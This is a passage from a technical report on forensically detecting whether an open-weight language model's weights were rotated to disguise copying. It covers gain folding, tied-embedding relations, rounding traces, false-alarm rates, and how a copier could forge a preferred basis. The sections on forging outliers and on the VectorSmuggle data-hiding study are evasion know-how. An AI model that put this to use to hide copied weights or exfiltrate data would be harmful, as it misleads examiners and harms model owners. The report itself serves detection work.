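In the two-coordinate example, folding and rotating turned the column (1, 1) into (1.768, 1.061). Dividing its entries by invented gains of 0.5 and 2 gives (3.536, 0.530). The same gains turn the normalized stream (1.131, 0.849) into (0.566, 1.697), and the readout is still 2.9. Adding invented gains takes one division per row and no training, so ordinary-looking gains are not evidence that a Llama-style model is in its original basis.

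The gains should also fit the weights, however. Let wᵢ be row i of all the matrices that follow a normalization layer, placed end to end. The loss depends on gᵢ and wᵢ only through their product gᵢwᵢ. Let p be the gradient with respect to that product. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

- gᵢ changes at the rate −wᵢ·p,
- wᵢ changes at the rate −gᵢp,
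- gᵢ² and ‖wᵢ‖² therefore both change at the rate −2gᵢ(wᵢ·p).

The difference gᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖² stays constant, so coordinates with larger gains should have longer rows. Wang and colleagues use this law in a one-layer model, where the constant is 1. The law does not hold under Adam, and developers disagree about whether to apply weight decay to gains, so any such relation in a real checkpoint would be looser.

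Some evidence links gains to row lengths at the most extreme coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found very small gains at outlier coordinates, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that most reading matrices have unusually small weights there. Neither result shows how closely gains and row lengths are related at other coordinates.

Invented gains would produce the opposite relation. After a random rotation, each folded row mixes all the old rows, so the rows have nearly equal lengths unless a few directions dominate the matrix. Dividing row i by g′ᵢ then makes its length almost inversely proportional to its gain. If the invented gains range from 0.2 to 0.8, the row with the smallest gain is about four times as long as the row with the largest.

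An examiner can plot log row length against log gain and look for a slope near −1. The copier cannot remove this relationship by choosing different gains, because the product of gain and row length stays nearly constant for any choice. Making the gains nearly equal would hide the slope, but uniform gains are themselves suspicious.

The examiner should fold any gains into the weights before looking for outlier rows. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* counts how many of the query, key, value and output matrices have an outlier at the same coordinate. A single tiny invented gain would lengthen the same row in the query, key and value matrices, creating a false outlier in all three.

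A high cosine similarity between two models' gains is weak evidence of copying. Sionic AI re-examined an allegation that the language model Solar was derived from another, GLM. The allegation rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their gains. Two unrelated lists, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, would have the same similarity, because 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0025) = 0.99. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them avoids this.

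### A tied embedding table and head

Many smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, use one matrix E as both embedding table and head, which is called weight tying. After folding and rotating, the two differ:

- embedding table: A = E Q
- head, with a row per token: B = E diag(g) Q

Here g is the final norm's gain vector, and A and B are proportional only if all its entries are equal. For Llama 3.2 3B, storing B separately adds 128,256 × 3,072 entries, about 394 million, and makes the model about 12% larger. In the Hugging Face format, `tie_word_embeddings` changes from true to false in the configuration, and an `lm_head.weight` tensor appears in the checkpoint.

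The copier cannot make the matrices equal again by choosing new final gains if the rotation mixes coordinates with different gains, because Qᵀ diag(g) Q would have to be diagonal and it is not. A signed permutation avoids this problem because the gains move with their coordinates, so one matrix can still serve both purposes.

Separate matrices alone prove little, since many larger models have them from the start. But in a rotated model they obey an exact relation:

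B = A S, where S = Qᵀ diag(g) Q

The examiner can fold any gains on the final norm into the head and estimate S by least squares. For Llama 3.2 3B, S has about 9.4 million entries, and the matrix it has to reproduce has 394 million. Two separately trained matrices would not fit this well.

S also distinguishes folding from rotation. If someone only folded the gains, S is diagonal. If they also rotated the model, S has off-diagonal entries, its eigenvalues are the original gains, and its eigenvectors point along the original axes. In the two-coordinate example, S is [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. Rounding makes it hard to separate axes with nearly equal gains, but axes with unusual gains should stand out. This follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. Further training of either matrix would weaken the fit.

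### LayerNorm models converted to RMSNorm

Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm before a rotation removes the residual stream's component along the all-ones direction. After the rotation, the weights that write to the stream have no component along the rotated image of that direction.

The examiner can stack the embedding table, all the writing matrices, and any biases in the writing layers, then look for a direction in which the whole stack is zero up to rounding error. If that direction is (1, 1, …, 1), the model was converted and then either not rotated or rotated in a way that left this direction in place. A random rotation Q moves it to (1, 1, …, 1)Q, which looks like any other random direction. A plain Hadamard rotation built by doubling moves it to a coordinate axis, so one coordinate is zero for every token.

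Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that a LayerNorm layer's output, after the gains are applied, never varies along the direction (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d), while RMSNorm has no such direction that can be calculated from the gains alone. At random initialization, they found the predicted direction in all nine LayerNorm models and none of the five RMSNorm models.

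Training can also suppress directions. Shirodkar and Narayanan found an unexpected dead direction in the residual stream of Gemma 4 31B. A direction with little activity is therefore weaker evidence of conversion than one that no weight matrix writes to.

The conversion can also leave a bias that the original model lacks. GPT-2's output head normally has no bias, but it would need one with 50,257 entries, one per token, to absorb the final LayerNorm's offset.

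### Zeros and duplicate rows

Some pruning methods set individual weights to zero, and a rotation makes these weights nonzero. The example's Q turns (3, 0) into (2.121, 2.121). If half the weights in a file are exactly zero, nobody has applied a full random rotation since the file was pruned. A lack of zeros is evidence of a rotation only if the developer describes the file as pruned, and even then later training could have removed the zeros.

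A rotation that acts within each row keeps all-zero rows zero and identical rows identical. An embedding table may have all-zero rows for unused tokens, or identical rows for several tokens that training never touched. These rows can connect a rotated file with a known model that has the same pattern, but they can't show that a rotation happened. A copier can remove this evidence by overwriting the rows of unused tokens with noise, which leaves the model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

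### Rounding

Rotating a bfloat16 model and saving it again in bfloat16 should leave no obvious rounding pattern, because the new weights are limited to the same set of values as those in any other bfloat16 file. Rounding changes a typical weight by about 0.17%, but an examiner cannot measure this error directly without the unrounded weights.

Converting a checkpoint from bfloat16 to float16 can leave evidence against a rotation. Bfloat16 has seven fraction bits and float16 has ten, so the conversion leaves the last three fraction bits at zero, except in very small numbers. If someone rotates the model before saving it in float16, each weight has only about a one-in-eight chance of ending in three zeros. If all the weights end that way, the model was not rotated after it was last saved in bfloat16. The absence of this pattern is only weak evidence of rotation, because any training or merging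 in higher precision would also destroy it.

Weights converted from an 8-bit file to 16 bits show a similar pattern. The 8-bit file stores each weight as one of at most 256 levels, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares, so each group has at most 256 different values after conversion. A rotation usually produces many more. Quantizing the rotated weights to 8 bits creates a new set of levels and hides the change.

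Rounding is more useful for confirming a guess at the rotation. An examiner who suspects a particular Hadamard matrix can reverse it in a writing matrix, where no gains interfere. If the guess is right and the original file was in bfloat16, the weights should return almost exactly to the bfloat16 grid. The rounding after rotation leaves noise of about 0.0017 times the matrix's typical weight. For a weight four times the typical size, the grid points are at least 0.0156 times the typical weight apart, or about nine times the noise. Weights this large should therefore cluster visibly around the grid points if the guess is right, but not if it is wrong. Even a Gaussian matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 would have about 1,060 weights at least this large.

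This test needs the exact rotation, including any random sign flips, so an examiner cannot try every possibility. It also fails if the original weights had 32-bit precision. These figures follow from the number formats and assume that nobody trained the model after rotating it.

### Strength and removal of each trace

| Trace | What produces it | What else could produce it | How easily a copier can remove it |
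|---|---|---|---|
| All gains equal 1 | Folding before a rotation | Folding alone, or training without gains | Very easily, by inventing gains |
| Row lengths inversely proportional to gains | Invented gains after a rotation | Other deliberate rescaling | Easily, but only by making the gains nearly uniform |
| Separate embedding table and head | Rotating a tied model | An ordinary untied design | Hard without changing the layout or the outputs |
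| Head equals embedding table times a symmetric, non-diagonal matrix | Rotating a tied model | No obvious ordinary cause | Hard, since it takes further training or other changes to the weights |
| A missing direction other than all-ones | Converting a LayerNorm model and rotating it | Pruning a direction, or unusual training | Hard to remove exactly |
| No zeros in a supposedly pruned model | Rotation after pruning | Later training, or a false description | Easily, by pruning again at some cost in quality |
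| Zero or duplicate embedding rows | Unused tokens, whose rows survive a rotation | The same rows in an unrotated model | Easily, by overwriting them |
| Missing trailing zeros or 8-bit levels | Rotation after the earlier rounding | Training or merging in higher precision | Easily, by rounding again |
| Weights return to a 16-bit grid when the examiner reverses a guessed rotation | Rotation of a 16-bit file | Very unlikely by chance | Fairly easily, with a little noise or training |

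## How often would the test be wrong about an honest model?

An honest model is one that nobody has rotated. Some honest models have so few outliers that they look rotated. How many of these an examiner will meet depends on how developers train their models. Developers now train most of the weights in several large open-weight families with Muon instead of Adam.

Suppose the examiner runs the randomization test on first-token kurtosis, clears a checkpoint if the p-value for high kurtosis is at most 0.01, and otherwise flags it as possibly rotated. Because the p-value is exact, this rule flags 99% of randomly rotated checkpoints. There is no such guarantee for false alarms, where the rule flags an honest model, so the only way to find their rate is to test real models.

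The closest evidence to a direct measurement is a survey of 24 open checkpoints by Chen and colleagues, in which four had no massive activations by the usual definition. The false-alarm rate in that group is probably well below four in 24, because the definition requires a coordinate about 1,000 times the median, while a coordinate at 6.4 times the root mean square already makes a random rotation very unlikely. Of those four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose peak was about 570 times the median, would pass easily, and the three Qwen3.5 models might pass too.

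But 24 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if all of them passed and were independent draws, the true rate could be as high as 12% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 independent honest models with no false alarms, and models from the same family are not independent. Nobody appears to have run such a study.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

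At least one public model would almost certainly set off a false alarm. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, wanted a model that survives 4-bit quantization without any repair after training. Their recipe makes three changes:

- Muon trains the matrices inside the blocks,
- each normalization layer has a single gain,
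- a learned square matrix follows the embedding table, and another precedes the head.

The extra matrices are needed because Adam still trains the embeddings, which could bring outliers back. Using Muon for the embeddings as well slowed training by another 6%. The matrices start out orthogonal and spread any large embedding coordinates over the whole stream. After training, the developer can multiply them into the embedding table and the head so that the released file has the usual layout.

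The table shows 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon plus one of the other two changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon alone does not remove the preferred basis. In the usual arrangement, with Adam on the embeddings and a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis was only 13% lower than with Adam throughout. Taking Adam off the embeddings lowered it much more, but still left it at 361. If first tokens have similar values, an examiner would clear every model in the table except the last. Each row is a single training run at one size, so the figures are a guide to the ranking rather than to the kurtosis of another Muon model.

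Park and colleagues also tested the full recipe in a longer run, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They found no outlier features at any stage and released the checkpoints.

Other evidence in such a file would also wrongly suggest rotation. A single gain per layer looks like the uniform gains that a copier might choose after folding. The merged embedding table is an Adam-trained table multiplied by a matrix that began as a rotation. Low kurtosis and uniform gains would both come from the same training recipe, so an examiner would be wrong to count them as two independent signs of rotation.

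These models still have attention sinks, so a sink without a spike does not show that somebody rotated the spike away.

False alarms will become more common if developers copy this recipe, and they have a reason to. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed, and after 4-bit quantization the trillion-token model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model.

### Open-weight families that use Muon

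*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that most open models are still trained with Adam, but lists Kimi K2 and K2.5 and GLM-4.5 and 4.7 as trained with Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek's 2026 models to the list.

The test's result depends on which weights Muon does not train. Standard implementations leave the embedding table and the head to AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step), as *MuonIO* (2026) notes before proposing a replacement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model family, states that Muon trains most of the model, while AdamW trains the embeddings, the head and the weights of all the RMSNorm layers. This setup is close to the one in the second row of the table above, which had a kurtosis of 1,575.

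The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) moves further from Adam. It keeps AdamW for the normalization weights but trains the token embeddings and the head with momentum followed by Sinkhorn balancing, mainly to save memory. Sinkhorn balancing usually means rescaling a matrix's rows and columns in turn until they are all of similar size. Each column of an embedding table belongs to one coordinate of the residual stream, so rescaling columns depends on the basis, just as Adam's step does. It is unclear whether this also produces outliers. It could enlarge a coordinate whose gradient is small but steady, or it could stop any one coordinate from growing much larger than the others.

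Nobody appears to have published first-token kurtosis for GLM, Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4. Judging from the smaller runs, the models with Adam-trained embeddings and gains probably kept a clear preferred basis. The weights are public, so running a few short prompts through each model would settle the question.

Two existing comparisons of Muon and Adam can't show whether a model's dominant direction lies on an axis, because they measure quantities that no rotation can change. Ruan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 124 and 354 million parameters with each optimizer and found a higher effective rank in Muon's hidden states, meaning the activations spread more evenly over independent directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports a similar difference in the query, key and value weights of two 561-million-parameter models. A more even spread might, however, leave less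 room for one direction to dominate.

### A fine-tuning comparison with one optimizer in both arms

*Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) seems to offer direct kurtosis figures for the two optimizers. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with LoRA for eight benchmarks, once with Adam and once with what they believed was Muon. Average activation kurtosis was between about 148 and 161 in every case. It was lower in the Muon arm on four benchmarks, lower in the Adam arm on two, and nearly equal on the other two. The largest gap between the arms was 2.6.

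According to a correction notice in the second version, the differences were so small because the training software had silently replaced the chosen optimizer with AdamW in both arms. The study therefore doesn't compare Adam with Muon.

Even a working version would have been weak evidence about pretraining, because Adam had already given this model its preferred basis and LoRA leaves the original weights in place. The kurtosis of the weights in the two arms agreed to within 0.0001. The figures do show that the outliers were still there after light fine-tuning on eight different tasks, so an adapter of this kind is unlikely to have removed them from an honest model.

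### Gating and altered normalization

Architecture can shrink spikes even when Adam trains all the parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each with AdamW and recorded the largest activation.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each layer's output | 9.8 | 520 |
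| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 186 |
| Gate on each attention head, the same for every token | 10.1 | 1,884 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its size. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. When the factor depends on the current token, the gate can turn off a head that has nothing to contribute, which removes the need for a sink. A factor that is the same for every token can't do this, and the spikes remained large in that variant.

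None of these changes hurt the model's predictions, so developers can adopt them freely. Ordinary optimization choices had less effect. The peak ranged from 1,447 to 12,275 across different learning rates, weight decay settings and values of Adam's β₂, and even the lowest value would be a massive activation in a typical model.

A small peak doesn't guarantee a false alarm, since kurtosis depends on how large the other coordinates are. Take a peak of 186 among 4,096 coordinates, with the rest Gaussian:

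- if the others have a root mean square of 1, κ₀ is about 3,270,
- if it is 5, κ₀ is about 263,
- if it is 20, κ₀ is about 4.6.

Even 4.6 is about 20 standard deviations above what a random rotation would give, so many gated models could pass. We can't tell which ones without their median activations.

The examiner should also check tokens other than the first in these models. When Kaul and colleagues changed only the attention softmax, kurtosis fell by about two thirds on the first token but barely changed on the others. A gate removes the need for an attention sink in much the same way, and Adam may still produce outlier features on the other tokens.

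The extra normalization in the second row is a poor predictor of peak size, so an examiner has to measure the model instead of relying on its configuration file. Gemma 3 also normalizes each layer's output, yet its 27-billion-parameter version had the largest peak in the survey by Chen and colleagues. Learned gains are the likely reason. Without them, RMSNorm limits each coordinate of a layer's output to √d, which is 64 at a width of 4,096, but a large gain raises the limit for its coordinate.

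Methods for training in low precision can have a similar effect. *μnit Scaling* (2025) trained models of 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters in 8-bit arithmetic, using a scheme that rescales values to keep them in a range that suits 8-bit formats. At every size, the standard models had outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP layers, and the rescaled models had none there. The study does not identify the mechanism.

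### Small models and unsuitable prompts

Outliers tend to grow with model size, so small honest models are more likely to look rotated. The weakest peak in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 122, was in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Small models may also have small attention heads, which seem to reduce outliers regardless of model size. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut each head from 128 dimensions to 8 without changing the number of heads, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291.

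The test can miss spikes that exist if the prompt or the recorded layer is unsuitable. In some Gemma models, spikes appear only after a beginning-of-sequence marker, and a recording of only the final layer may miss spikes that the model has already cancelled. The choice of first token matters less. Even in Qwen2.5 7B, only 1.6% of tokens fail to produce a spike in first position, so the chance that five randomly drawn first tokens would all fail is about one in a billion.

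All of these problems cause false alarms under the rule above, because it flags any checkpoint without visible outliers. A cautious examiner might also require extreme values in the MLP neurons, which would suggest that the model once had spikes in the residual stream too. This would prevent many false alarms, but the test would then miss rotated copies of small models with weak marks, and of large models if the prompts didn't trigger their spikes.

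If a model has no preferred basis, the test can't distinguish its rotated and unrotated versions under any decision rule, because it must give both the same result.

The test detects only rotations that mix the coordinates thoroughly, so it also misses small or partial ones. Suppose someone rotates the spike of 1,000 from the earlier example with one other coordinate by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The spike becomes 995, the other coordinate gets about 100, and κ₀ falls only from about 4,060 to 3,980. The examiner would clear this checkpoint even though it was rotated. Nobody would use such a rotation to prepare a model for quantization, because the spike is still there.

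### Rotated text embeddings

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), a study from outside language-model forensics, reports that two standard anomaly detectors did no better than chance at telling rotated text embeddings from clean ones. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that companies store to search documents by meaning. An insider could hide stolen data in an embedding by rotating it slightly, with the angles encoding the message. Wanger trained the detectors, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM, on clean embeddings before testing them on both kinds.

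Each result is an AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen rotated vector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each plane rotation mixes two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

| Vectors | Rotation | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 3,072 coordinates | default, with angles up to 0.1 radians | 0.50 | 0.50 |
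| Synthetic Gaussian, 384 coordinates | 1 to 200 plane rotations, up to 90° | at most 0.53 | at most 0.53 |
| Real, 3,072 coordinates | 52 separate planes, any angle | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Real, 3,072 coordinates | 205 separate planes, any angle | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Real, 3,072 coordinates | 410 separate planes, any angle | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Real, 3,072 coordinates | all 1,536 planes, any angle | 1.00 | 1.00 |

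The chance-level results come from two special cases, neither of which resembles a full random rotation of a residual stream with spikes. In the first row, the rotation is so small that the vectors' average cosine similarity to the originals is 1.000. In the second row, the vectors are Gaussian with no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution. With larger rotations of real embeddings, the detectors became nearly perfect. The real test set had only 41 vectors, but a repeat with over 10,000 embeddings of medical texts showed the same rise, from 0.83 for One-Class SVM with 52 planes rotated to 1.00 with all of them rotated.

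Wanger explains the low scores partly by saying that rotation preserves per-dimension marginal distributions, meaning the distribution of each coordinate's values. This is false in general. If two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 7 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives both a standard deviation of √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. The claim does hold for Gaussian vectors centered on zero with the same variance in every direction, which the synthetic experiment used. It doesn't hold for residual streams, where a coordinate that reaches 1,000 on every first token would generally not reach 1,000 after a rotation.

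The high scores don't carry over to a single checkpoint either, because those detectors were trained on clean embeddings from the same model, which served as a reference. The version of One-Class SVM used here works only from distances between vectors, and these don't change if the training and test vectors go through the same rotation. An examiner with one file of unknown history would have only vectors that share any rotation, so the detector would have almost no way to tell whether one had been applied.

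### Base rates

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when rotated models are rare. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 1 checkpoint in 1,000 has a random rotation, the rule flags 99% of those, and 5% of honest models lack outliers. Among 100,000 checkpoints:

- 100 are rotated, and the examiner flags 99 of them,
- 99,900 are honest, and the examiner flags 4,995 of them.

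Only 99 of the 5,094 flagged models, or about 2%, were rotated. A flag raised the probability that a model was rotated about 20-fold, but that probability was very low to begin with.

Running more prompts wouldn't help, because an honest model without outliers won't have any on the next thousand prompts either, so the same 4,995 models would fail again. Knowing how the developer trained the model helps much more. Suppose that 5% of honest models come from a recipe designed to avoid outliers, and that 98% of those lack them, compared with only 0.1% of other honest models. The overall false-positive rate is still about 5%, since 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 5%, but a flag is much stronger evidence of rotation for a model trained with another recipe than for one trained to avoid outliers.

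| What the examiner knows about the training | Honest models flagged | Flagged models that were rotated, if 1 in 1,000 is | The same, if 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2% | 69% |
| Ordinary recipe | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| Outlier-free recipe | 98% | 0.1% | 10% |

For a model from an outlier-free recipe, a flag doesn't change the probability that the model was rotated. For an ordinary recipe, a flag raises that probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. The last column shows a case where the examiner already has a reason for suspicion, such as a dispute over a particular model.

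Muon models with Adam-trained embeddings and gains are probably closer to the ordinary group, but this is a guess from one 1.4-billion-parameter model, which had a kurtosis of 1,575. An examiner testing a GLM or DeepSeek model should first measure an official checkpoint from the same family.

The developer is often the only source of information about how a model was trained, and someone hiding a rotated copy has a motive to claim that the training recipe avoids outliers. Training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints support that claim better than a sentence in the model's documentation.

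## Could someone forge a preferred basis after rotating?

Someone who rotates a model can forge a preferred basis, at least well enough to pass a test of first-token kurtosis. They can leave the outlier coordinates out of the rotation, choose a rotation that puts a dominant direction on a new axis, or train the rotated model until new outliers form. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on forging a basis, so much of what follows is inferred from algebra and from experiments done for other purposes.

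A rotation can turn the vectors x₁, …, xₙ into chosen vectors y₁, …, yₙ exactly when the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ and yᵢ·yⱼ are equal for every i and j. A forger can therefore choose which coordinates are large, but cannot change the lengths of the token vectors or the angles between them.

### Rotating everything except the outliers

A rotation that leaves k coordinates alone and mixes the other d − k at random has (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 free parameters, almost as many as a full rotation. The table shows the count for d = 4,096.

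| Spared coordinates | Free numbers | Share of a full rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,386,560 | 100% |
| 2 | 8,378,371 | 99.9% |
| 12 | 8,337,486 | 99.4% |
| 60 | 8,142,630 | 97.1% |

Leaving twelve coordinates out of the rotation would preserve LLaMA2-7B's two massive-activation coordinates and its ten outlier-feature coordinates. Only 0.3% of the entries would stay unmixed in each matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The outliers in the weights would also survive, because they belong to the same coordinates. The forger still has to fold the mixed coordinates' normalization gains into the weights, but can hide this with invented gains.

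Suppose a first token's residual vector has one coordinate of 1,000, ten of magnitude 20, and 4,085 that are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The forger leaves the largest coordinate unchanged and rotates the rest.

| | Original | Partial rotation | Full random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest divided by median | 1,480 | 1,060 | 5.7 |
| κ₀, all coordinates | 4,031 | 4,031 | 3.0 |
| κ₀ without the largest coordinate | 101 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

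The partial rotation spreads the ten medium coordinates over the rest of the stream. This has no visible effect on overall kurtosis, because the spike contributes nearly all of the sum of fourth powers. The examiner can see the change only after removing the spike.

### Testing the remaining coordinates

The randomization test extends to this case. The examiner sets aside the coordinates that stand out, keeps them fixed in every copy and randomly rotates the others. If those are exactly the spared coordinates, the p-value is exact for the same reason as before.

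Setting aside too many coordinates biases κ₀ downward. Deleting the ten largest of 4,096 Gaussian magnitudes lowers it from 3 to about 2.85, and an examiner could mistake that drop for a faint trace of a Hadamard rotation. If the examiner deletes coordinates because they are the largest, the same rule has to be applied to each copy after its rotation.

Besides measuring kurtosis within single tokens, the examiner can compare the average squared size of each remaining coordinate over a long text. A random rotation makes these averages nearly equal, with a relative spread of about √(2/r), where r is the effective number of directions that carry the variation. With r = 200, the spread is 10%. If some of these averages are several times as large as others, no rotation has thoroughly mixed the remaining coordinates.

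A forger can respond by leaving more coordinates unrotated. If the ten medium coordinates in the example also stay fixed, the remaining coordinates contain only Gaussian noise, and rotating them changes nothing measurable, even though the rotation keeps 99.5% of its degrees of freedom. How well the test works therefore depends on how far the preferred basis of unrotated models extends beyond their outliers, which nobody appears to have measured.

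### Moving a dominant direction onto an axis

If a forger starts with a checkpoint that someone else has already rotated, or with a model that never had outliers on its axes, there are no axis-aligned outliers to preserve. The forger can still choose a rotation that places any single direction on an axis, and doing so leaves 99.95% of the rotation's parameters free.

First-token kurtosis is especially easy to forge this way. If every prompt starts with the same beginning-of-sequence marker, the marker's vector at a given depth is always the same, because the first token attends only to itself. Rotating that vector onto an axis gives a κ₀ of 4,096 at that depth in any model of width 4,096. It also raises κ₀ at other depths. Where the marker's vector has a cosine of only 0.3 with the chosen direction, the forged coordinate holds 9% of the squared length and κ₀ is still about 36.

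Rotation invariants reveal the forgery if the model never had spikes. Rotation preserves a vector's length, and no coordinate can exceed that length. If every token's vector has a length of about 64, as Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 would give, the forged spike is at most 64. That is about 95 times the median magnitude, far below the factor of 1,000 in the usual definition of a massive activation. High kurtosis in the first token is therefore suspicious if its vector is no longer than those of neighboring tokens.

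Existing methods already tune rotations to reduce outliers, using kurtosis and similar statistics. *KurTail* and the method of Gadhikar and colleagues are examples, and the second does not run the model on any data. Xiang and Zhang refine a rotation with a loss that gives extra weight to the rare tokens with massive activations, and a single data sample was enough to improve a quantized LLaMA3-70B. Nobody appears to have reversed such an objective to create outliers, but these results suggest that a forger would need little data.

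### One rotation for every layer

The forger cannot choose a different rotation for each layer, because the embedding and all the layers' outputs have to be in the same coordinates before the model adds them. For example, adding a layer output of (1, 3) to the earlier stream (7, 1) gives (8, 4), which has length 8.94. If the forger rotates the stream to (5.657, 4.243) but leaves the output alone, the sum is (6.657, 7.243), which has length 9.84, so the model computes something else. Changing coordinates between layers would require an extra matrix, which the standard layout has no place for. The forger of a Llama 3.1 8B copy therefore has a single rotation, with 8.4 million free numbers, to make about 8 billion weights look natural.

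This helps the examiner less than one might expect. Suppose the model had real spikes, a full rotation spread them out, and the forger now moves their common direction onto an axis. Several relations then come out right with no further work:

- The spike rises, stays level and disappears at the usual depths, because every layer shares the rotation.
- Full stops and newlines get the same spike as the first token. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of all such tokens point in almost the same direction after the layer that writes the spikes.
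- The down matrix has unusually large entries at the new coordinate, because the neurons that produce the spike write along the direction that the forger moved.

### Relations that would look wrong

Relations that involve other directions of the stream are harder to fake. Outlier features on ordinary tokens normally occupy other coordinates, and moving the spike's direction leaves them mixed. The first token would then have a κ₀ in the thousands, and ordinary tokens would have about 3. This gap is suspicious but not conclusive, because Kaul and colleagues produced a milder version of it (446 and 20) by training with OrthoAdam and one gain per layer.

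A forged basis may also have the wrong number of spikes. A forger who only maximizes kurtosis would merge Llama 3.1 8B's two first-token spikes into one coordinate of about 407, raising κ₀ from about 2,060 to nearly 4,096. A more careful forger would split the direction between two axes in a plausible ratio.

An examiner can also compare the embeddings with the norm gains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the embeddings of delimiter tokens, such as full stops, are nearly parallel to the list of learned gains. A random rotation reduces the cosine between an embedding and any fixed list of gains to around 1/64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The forger could invent gains parallel to the rotated embedding, but this would detectably change the row lengths of the next matrix, so the examiner should check the gains against both the embeddings and those row lengths.

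Principal components would be a natural choice for someone who wants uneven coordinates but doesn't know the original axes. In that basis, every pair of coordinates is uncorrelated over the text used to compute the components, which would not be expected from ordinary training. If correlations on fresh text were also near zero for almost every pair, that would suggest someone chose the basis this way.

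Tuning a rotation for one statistic can also spoil another. The rotations of Gadhikar and colleagues worked better than Hadamard rotations for quantizing weights alone, but worse when the activations were also quantized to 4 bits. A forger who optimizes the activations may leave the weights looking unnatural, so a test should check both.

The thresholds for such a joint test have to be loose, because unrotated models differ. In the standard models that Vemula trained for *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, a single coordinate was the largest in 54% of layers at 160 million parameters and in 92% at 290 million. Spike size is no better as a fixed standard. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

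### Training new marks into a rotated model

Adam works in whatever coordinates the file uses, so further training could create outliers on the new axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett show that even a small rotation can change what Adam learns. When they trained two-layer networks on two-dimensional data, rotating the data by π/32 radians (less than six degrees) changed the learned boundary from a curve to a straight line. But they trained these networks from scratch, so the result doesn't show that Adam would move a trained model's existing structure to the new axes.

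A forger cannot create a preferred basis by training a randomly rotated model with a rotation-equivariant optimizer such as SGD. If each normalization layer keeps a single gain, the null hypothesis of the randomization test stays exactly true however long the training lasts.

We know how quickly Adam creates the marks of a preferred basis only for models trained from scratch. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through 143,000 training steps. None had massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model and 3,200 times the median in the largest. This ratio usually peaked within 60,000 steps in early and late layers. In the middle layers, it was still rising when training ended, roughly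 with the logarithm of the step number.

Other models show similarly gradual growth. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) cites an earlier experiment with BERT-medium, a small text-encoding model, in which outliers appeared around step 50,000 of 250,000. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that the length of the first token's vector grew linearly throughout the pretraining of OLMo-7B. But a vector's length doesn't depend on the basis, so this growth alone doesn't show how fast an outlier aligns with an axis.

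In *RoLoRA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to rotating a model and then training it. They applied Hadamard rotations to LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 models and fine-tuned them with LoRA on 52,000 instructions. Average activation kurtosis stayed low over about 15,000 steps, far below that of an unrotated model fine-tuned in the same way. So new outliers did not grow, but the original weights were frozen and the model had an extra rotation inside each MLP, so full training with Adam might give a different result.

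### Old marks tend to persist

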